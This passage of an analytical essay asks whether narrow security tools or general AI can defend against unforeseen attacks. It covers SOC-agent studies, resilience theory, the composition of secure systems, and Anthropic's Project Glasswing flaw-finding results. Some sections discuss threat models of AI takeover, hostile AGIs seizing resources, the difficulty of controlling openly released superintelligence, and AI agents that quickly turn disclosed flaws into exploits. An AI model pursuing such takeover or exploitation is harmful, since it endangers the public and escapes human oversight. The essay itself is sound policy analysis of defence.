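In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave models a harder task. For each of 1,247 alerts from a recorded network, the model had to search the records itself and decide whether to involve a human analyst. Under five standard ways of organising the work, the models missed between 40% and 70% of the 225 alerts that came from attacks. A common mistake was to treat an unsuccessful search as evidence that nothing was wrong. This would be especially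 dangerous with a new kind of attack, which might leave no trace where investigators normally look.

The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and forwarded about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless ones. At that rate, the 1,000 false alarms for each real attack would shrink to about a dozen, few enough for a person to check.

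However, the test contained few surprises. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither rule ever reacted to harmless activity. Anyone who knew this could have caught 98% of them, with no false alarms, by passing on every alert from those two rules. The results are therefore good evidence that the new system investigates better than the standard ones, but weak evidence about how well it handles unfamiliar attacks.

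A new attack may also look normal. Jibunoh and colleagues argue that zero-days exploit a new flaw but the attackers' behaviour is mostly familiar, so a detector that looks for strange behaviour may miss them. They point out that no such detector noticed Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, in the eight years before its disclosure. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because attackers are not known to have used the flaw for most of that time, so detectors may have had no attacks to detect. The paper's main finding partly favours narrow tools. If intruders behave in familiar ways once they are inside, a tool that watches for that behaviour can catch them even when their way in was new.

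### Recovering instead of predicting

Some writers think defenders should spend less effort on predicting attacks and more on recovering from them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) from resilience (coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them). He thought anticipation made sense when people could predict a danger confidently and knew what to do about it. Otherwise, they would spend heavily on dangers that never came and have less left for the ones that did, whereas money, knowledge and spare capacity kept in reserve would be useful against almost any danger.

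Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer and military historian, reached a similar conclusion about war in *On Flexibility* (2011). He argues that armies cannot reliably predict an enemy's new weapons or methods, so they should prepare to adapt quickly, through varied equipment, flexible organisation and commanders who are free to improvise. In one of his examples, from July 1943, British bombers dropped clouds of metal strips that blinded German radar. The German air defences had depended on ground controllers who used radar to guide individual fighters. Within weeks the Germans switched to methods that relied less on precise radar, and British losses rose again. Finkel also describes France in 1940, which failed to recover from the speed of the German advance and was defeated in six weeks.

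Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people cannot work out most of AI's risks before it is in use, so policy should aim at resilience. They include in this preparing in advance, for example by setting up early warning systems, protecting whistleblowers and helping the people who maintain software to adopt AI. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because a society that relies on one model shares all of that model's weaknesses.

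They also want the main defences against misuse to be at the target, not in the AI model. In a phishing campaign, for example, the model that writes a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a criminal, because only the attacker knows how the steps of the attack fit together. Email filters, secure browsers and limits on access work regardless of who or what wrote the message. On this view, defenders can benefit from capable AI without needing a general AI to foresee every plan.

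Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to benefit more than attackers from AI that finds software flaws, because defenders can examine their own systems first. But finding a flaw first only helps if people install the fix quickly, and in 2026 attackers exploited flaws with published fixes much more often than the year before.

### When the first attack is the last

Resilience presupposes that somebody survives the first attack with the means to recover. Whether this is a serious objection depends on the harm.

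Recovery is possible after most computer attacks. A company can restore files from backups and replace its machines, and other companies can learn from the attack. Even after the attacks of September 2001, American institutions could still change their defences. But the victims of such attacks do not recover, so resilience protects societies better than it protects individuals.

The objection is stronger when damage grows faster than people can respond. If an outbreak doubles every three days, it grows about a thousandfold in 30 days but only 32-fold in 15. Halving the response time therefore makes a large difference, but only if the means to respond already exist. If a government orders masks after the outbreak begins, they may arrive too late, while air-cleaning equipment that is already installed works from the first day.

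Some harms are irreversible but limited. If someone has recorded encrypted messages and later learns to break the encryption, new encryption protects only future messages.

The objection is decisive for harms that would destroy the ability to respond, such as human extinction or a permanent seizure of power by an AI or a small group. Even a 1% yearly risk of such an event adds up to a chance of about 39% over 50 years. Only prevention would reduce that chance, since skill at recovery would not help.

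Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They consider it a speculative risk that an AI with the wrong goals will cause a catastrophe, and they do not try to describe the world beyond the next stage of AI. But they concede that some of their proposals, such as releasing powerful models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing those proposals cautiously and being ready to change course. That is reasonable if a warning comes before a model is released, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

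### Which version of the premise survives?

Default deny, memory-safe languages, isolation and clean air are all narrow defences, yet they stop attacks that their designers never imagined. The premise that narrow defences stop only foreseen attacks is true only of tools that work from a list of threats, such as the antivirus programs that Ranum criticised.

Every defence still relies on some assumption and fails against an attack that breaks it. Defenders therefore have to work out what they must not lose and which assumptions their barriers depend on, rather than anticipate every possible attack. This list is shorter but still difficult to complete. Chip designers, for example, did not realise how much depended on the assumption that Spectre broke. Knowing about a weakness may not be enough either, as the failed attempts to protect the Go program KataGo showed. Defenders can discover some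 of their false assumptions from attacks whose harm people can recover from, but barriers against irrecoverable harm have to be in place and work the first time.

The greatest danger is that all the barriers rely on the same assumption. Suppose a target has three barriers, and a new attack has an independent 10% chance of getting past each one. Its chance of getting past all three is 0.1%. If 2% of new attacks break an assumption that all three barriers share, and so get past all of them, the overall chance of success rises to about 2.1%. A fourth barrier with the same 10% failure rate would reduce this to about 0.2% if it did not rely on that assumption, but would barely reduce it if it did.

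## Can narrow tools cover attacks that cross several domains?

Even if narrow defences stop many unforeseen attacks, they might leave a dangerous gap between domains. Suppose a company has excellent separate tools for monitoring its network, screening its payments, and checking its suppliers and visitors. An attacker who can plan across all these domains might combine steps that each look harmless within their own domain, and none of the tools is designed to examine the steps together. This is the strongest form of the argument for general AI, because improving the individual tools would not close the gap.

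The number of ways an attack could combine fields grows faster than the number of narrow tools. Ten fields need ten tools, one for each, but they form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. An eleventh field would need only one more tool, but it would add 10 pairs and 45 groups of three.

These counts exaggerate the problem, because two fields are dangerous together only if something can pass between them, such as money, data, goods or a person's trust. Almost nothing passes between a hospital's air filters and its payroll software, for example. Defenders also don't need a separate tool for every pair of fields, since ten tools can all report to one place. But whoever receives the reports must understand all ten fields, which a narrow system by definition cannot do.

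### Blocking a step the attack needs

An attack that crosses many fields usually needs many steps, which gives defenders many chances to stop it. Take the five-step chains made from 200 techniques again, and suppose that narrow tools completely block only 40 of the techniques, chosen at random. The share of chains that avoid all 40 is

160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × 157/197 × 156/196 ≈ 0.32

Blocking a fifth of the techniques therefore breaks about two-thirds of the chains. Longer chains do worse. With ten steps, only about 10% survive.

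However, attackers do not choose their chains at random. The surviving 32% is almost 100 billion chains, including those that make no sense, and an attacker who finds out which techniques the tools block can choose a chain that avoids them. The calculation is a good guide only for attackers who commit to a plan without testing it.

Defenders, too, can choose which techniques to block, and that choice matters more than the number they block. About 420,000 chains use five particular stages in a fixed order. Blocking 40 of the 200 techniques at random leaves about 138,000 of these chains. Blocking all of the roughly 13 techniques at any one of the five stages stops all of them.

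The best stage to block is often the last one, where the attacker has the fewest alternatives. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, a progress report from May 2026, describes an attack on a bank that crossed several domains. The attacker took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls to support a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Claude Mythos Preview, a general model, helped the bank detect and stop it. But every version of this plan ends with a payment, so a bank could stop many such attacks by calling customers on a number it already holds to confirm large payments, however the attacker got into the email account.

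### When every step looks harmless

A tool can block a step in an attack only if it can tell that step from ordinary activity. Hezbollah's purchase of the sabotaged pagers looked normal, so a program that screened purchases for fraud might have found nothing wrong.

The evidence of an attack is sometimes scattered across several tools. Suppose that one customer in 10,000 is an attacker, and that three tools each detect a sign that is ten times as common among attackers as among other customers. Each sign alone raises the chance that the customer is an attacker to only about 0.1%, which is too low to act on. If the three signs are independent, together they raise it to about 9%, which is high enough to justify a closer look.

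A simple program could combine the reports if it had data linking them to the same customer and a weight for each sign. For a familiar type of fraud, a bank can estimate the weights from past cases. A new kind of attack has no past cases, so somebody has to see why a delivery, a new employee and a software update might be connected, which takes some knowledge of all three fields.

### Secure parts can make an insecure whole

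Computer scientists have studied a precise version of this problem since the 1980s. They wanted systems that handle both secret and public information to satisfy noninterference, meaning that nothing the users of secret information do affects what the users of public information see. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that systems can each satisfy a condition of this kind on their own but violate it when connected.

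A small device shows how this can happen. It receives a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) and a second protected bit, and generates a third bit at random. It publishes a 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1s, and a 0 otherwise. The random bit makes the published bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so the published bit reveals nothing about the secret. The device also sends the random bit through a protected output that only people with clearance can read. But if somebody connects this output to the input for the second protected bit, the random bit counts twice and cancels out, so the device publishes the secret. An inspector who checked only that protected outputs go to protected inputs would have approved the connection.

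Later research showed when designers can avoid such failures. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives if the connections contain no feedback, meaning that nothing a system sends out can return to it. They also gave a method for connecting systems safely when there is feedback. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) described a stricter condition, restrictiveness, that survives any connection. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) identified another such condition and showed that joining parts can create security, so some arrangements are secure as a whole even though nobody has proved that each part is secure.

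Engineers do not always use security conditions that still hold when programs are combined. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found that two programs can each satisfy the condition that several practical security tools enforce, but be insecure when they run side by side. SoS-VO's project summary, *Secure Composition of Systems and Policies*, reports that attackers have exploited interactions between secure parts in web browsers, network protocols and other software.

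These theorems are about information leaks between computer systems, so they prove nothing about a fraud detector and a lock on a warehouse door. But they do refute the general claim that perfect parts must add up to a perfect defence. They also suggest looking for feedback between safeguards, which is common in everyday security. For example, two companies may each accept an account with the other as proof of a customer's identity. A defender can find such loops by checking how each safeguard relies on the others.

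### Who could watch the gaps?

The most familiar way to cover attacks that cross several domains is to give narrow tools to human teams. People can think across fields, as the planners of the pager attack did, and they have the authority to stop a payment or search a building. The experts who studied seven innovative terrorist attacks thought ordinary police work could have exposed several of them.

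Time is the main constraint. If ten specialists held a one-hour meeting each week for every pair of fields, each would spend nine hours a week in meetings. If they met for every group of three fields, each would spend 36 hours, almost the whole working week. A real team would concentrate on the few combinations that threaten something important, but would have to guess which ones those are. It would also be too slow against an attack that finished within minutes.

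Sharing information across fields also creates a risk, because any person or system with access to all of it is a valuable target. After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies relaxed some of the rules that kept secret material in separate compartments. Wider access helped analysts connect reports, but it also made possible the huge leak by Edward Snowden, a contractor, in 2013.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects very advanced AI to take the form of many services that perform bounded tasks, instead of a single agent with its own goals. One service would develop new ones, so defenders who noticed a gap between payments and logistics could quickly get a tool for it. Drexler also argues that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still do only one job. A translation program, for example, translates better if it has knowledge of the text's subject.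 A tool that guards one field could similarly have enough knowledge of others to recognise an unusual combination.

This is a strong reply to the assumption that only a general agent could connect the fields. But a person or another service still has to notice the gap and decide which services to combine. People would limit the system's speed. If a service does this across most fields, the whole system is general in the sense used here, even though each component is narrow. Drexler accepts this description, and his subtitle presents the services as a form of general intelligence. His proposal is therefore more an alternative to a general agent than to general AI. It would let services compete and check one another's work, but he warns that the same services could help bad actors or make it easier to build dangerous agents.

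A single general AI could read every report itself instead of passing information between specialists, and it could compare thousands of combinations in the time a human team needs for one. But it would need access to almost everything, and one flaw in it could expose every field at once. If it also had to stop fast attacks, its owners would have to let it act before they had checked its reasoning.

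### Byrnes's doubts about a general defender

Even a well-behaved general AI might fail to defend against such attacks. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, gives several reasons. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust good AIs enough to let them do what is necessary, and the good AIs may lack resources.

Byrnes also doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. He considers three extreme measures: preventing everyone from building general AI, by force if necessary; relying on friendly AIs that people could not correct or switch off; and building an enormous defence system after a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these successfully.

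Byrnes's pessimism depends on conditions that may not hold everywhere. The balance between attack and defence differs between fields. For example, a program with no memory errors is a much harder target than a city with no protection against a new disease. Resources could favour either side, because a hostile AI can steal money and computing power while defenders have to obey the law, but defenders start with most of the world's money and computers. His scenarios also become less likely if the first hostile systems are weaker than the ones defending against them.

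Lack of trust in an AI matters most when it must act during an emergency. An electricity company might refuse to let an AI disconnect a power station, but accept an AI-written software fix that engineers had a month to check. If a barrier is already in place and works automatically, nobody has to trust a judgement made during the attack. This is a reason to prepare defences in advance, whoever designs them.

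If Byrnes is right, it is doubtful that either a general AI or narrow tools could fill the gaps. His reasons mainly support preventing hostile AI.

### Socher's case that defenders can cover everything

The AI researcher Richard Socher is much more optimistic. In *AI Safety Paradox*, he argues that cheap intelligence will eventually help defenders more than attackers. He assumes that a system has a large but finite number of weak points, *N<sub>d</sub>*. If defenders have a budget *B<sub>d</sub>* and each weak point costs *c* to protect, they can protect

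*N* = *B<sub>d</sub>* / *c*

of them. As intelligence becomes cheaper, *c* falls towards zero, and at some point *N* reaches *N<sub>d</sub>*. Attackers benefit from lower costs too, but they then have nothing left to find. Socher expects defenders to have the larger budget in most cases, and he states two conditions under which the argument would fail: if the number of weak points is infinite, or if costs fall greatly for attackers but not for defenders.

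Whether the number is manageable depends on whether defenders count complete attacks or the techniques used in them. Protecting separately against 304 billion five-step chains, at $1,000 each, would cost about $300 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. Blocking each of the 200 techniques that make up the chains would cost $200,000 at the same price. Socher's argument is much more plausible for techniques, or for whole classes of flaw, than for complete attacks.

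But defenders cannot know that their list of techniques is complete. Before 2014, spending more on published techniques would not have added Rowhammer to the list. In biology, Socher cites an estimate that only about 40,000 viruses are viable threats to people, but it comes from an AI agent's analysis, which is weak evidence that no threats are missing. Even if the estimate were correct, protecting against 99% of those viruses would leave an attacker 400 to choose from.

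The more serious problem is that intelligence is only part of the cost. Somebody may have to test a vaccine on volunteers, replace a lock or persuade a hospital to restart its computers. If *i* is the cost of intelligence for each weak point and *f* is the cost of everything else, defenders can protect *B<sub>d</sub>* / (*i* + *f*) of them. Suppose the budget is $10 million and *f* is $1,000:

| Cost of intelligence per weak point | Protected if there are no other costs | Protected if other costs are $1,000 |
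|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 909 |
| $100 | 100,000 | 9,091 |
| $0 | No limit | 10,000 |

Once intelligence is cheap, making it cheaper hardly helps defenders, because their other costs still limit them. AI and robots may eventually reduce those costs too. An attacker also has other costs, but needs to pay them for only one successful attack.

### Let a general model search, but deploy only the fixes

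Defenders can take a middle course between relying on narrow tools alone and having a general AI defend everything. People supervise a general model while it looks for weaknesses, check what it finds, and then deploy only fixes and narrow tools. The defence benefits from the model's breadth, but the model never controls a power grid or a payment system. Because the search happens before an attack, people have time to reject the model's mistakes.

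Project Glasswing is a well-documented attempt at this in software. Anthropic started it on 7 April 2026 with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, reports that more than 40 other organisations also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the project later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries.

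The model found flaws that had survived years of scrutiny. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the first few weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

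Repairs to open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, have been much slower. Anthropic searches this software itself and publishes a record of the results:

| Date in 2026 | Findings | Recorded as fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 | 0.4% |
| Early September | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Between the two dates, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but recorded only 15 more fixes.

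### Why so few fixes?

Maintainers cannot fix flaws they don't know about. By September, Anthropic had reported fewer than one in ten of its findings, because people first had to confirm that each flaw was real and write a careful report. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Once reported, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix.

Some findings also turn out to be wrong, or less important than the model estimated. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91% were real flaws, but that only 62% were high or critical. Garrity later found a similar difference among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. By November, the record included 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings Anthropic had withdrawn.

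The number of fixes is probably too low, however. Garrity notes that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes in September, about twice as many as the detailed record. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without reporting them there. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing the model. Companies that used a separate Anthropic tool, based on a less capable public model, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies repairing their own code.

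VulnCheck calls the results underwhelming partly because attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that Anthropic is credited with finding. This is weak evidence of failure, because the project is meant to find flaws before attackers do, and a low number could also be a sign of success. Outsiders have trouble judging which it is. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic withholds them because attackers could use them before people have installed the fixes.

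Attackers are also getting faster at using what becomes public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. Keeping a flaw quiet until a fix is ready therefore gives less protection than it used to. A project that finds flaws much faster than people can repair them also accumulates a long list of unrepaired flaws that it has to keep secret.

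In October, Anthropic tried to shorten the process. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes a free scanner that sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes. VulnCheck objects that this leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. In Socher's formula, the scanner makes intelligence even cheaper, but it only shifts part of the remaining work from Anthropic's reviewers to volunteers.

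Anthropic recommends measures that do not depend on fixing each flaw in time, such as safer default settings, two-step login and thorough records of network activity. A general model can therefore help most when defenders use it to strengthen protection against whole classes of attack, so that an unfixed flaw does less damage.

### What Glasswing cannot cover

All the work Anthropic planned for Glasswing concerns software. Mythos Preview can combine several flaws into one attack, as it did against Linux, but those flaws were all in software. People who want a general defender worry most about attacks that combine software with suppliers, physical access and persuasion, and the project was not meant to look for those.

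Its method would be hard to extend to them, because reviewers could not test most of the model's ideas as they test software flaws. Repairs would also be slower. Engineers can send the same software fix to millions of users, but fixing a weakness in a hospital or a port could take years, because people might have to change contracts, buildings and habits. The list of unfixed problems would be dangerous until then.

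The model might be more useful outside software if people used it to identify assumptions instead of attacks. They could use it to compare the procedures of a bank, a telephone company and a delivery firm, and find that all three accept the same document as proof of identity. Staff could check this in a day and, if it was true, add a different kind of proof. Organisations could also test particular combinations of attacks in exercises that everyone responsible had approved. These exercises would be slow and cover few possibilities, but they would show whether an alarm in one department reaches the people in another who can act on it.

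### The middle course needs a general model

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and attributes its success at finding flaws to its skill in programming and reasoning. A country that gave up general AI completely would not have such a model. For software alone, the country might manage with a narrow model trained only to analyse code. No published comparison shows how much worse the narrow model would be. But searching for weaknesses that span many fields requires knowledge of all of them, so either people or a general system would have to do it.

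Aguirre would still permit general systems of about average human ability, but Mythos Preview doesn't fit that description well. Anthropic judged it better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it found nearly all of the early flaws without human guidance. A regulator would have to decide whether supervision and limited access were enough to offset the risk from its abilities.

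Anthropic widened access in October 2026 by introducing three levels of access to its more advanced security capabilities. Security professionals can apply for the level that suits their work. Wider access lets more defenders find flaws in their own systems, but it also gives more people a chance to misuse or steal the model. Anthropic expected from the beginning that other companies would soon develop models with similar abilities, so defenders may have only a limited time to search for flaws before attackers can do the same.

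A government could try to preserve that lead by banning such models except in a few guarded laboratories, much like the ones Bengio proposes. The laboratories would search for weaknesses and release only the fixes. This would avoid giving a general AI control over the defence, but building one would still be dangerous, and the lead would last only until somebody stole a copy or built another.
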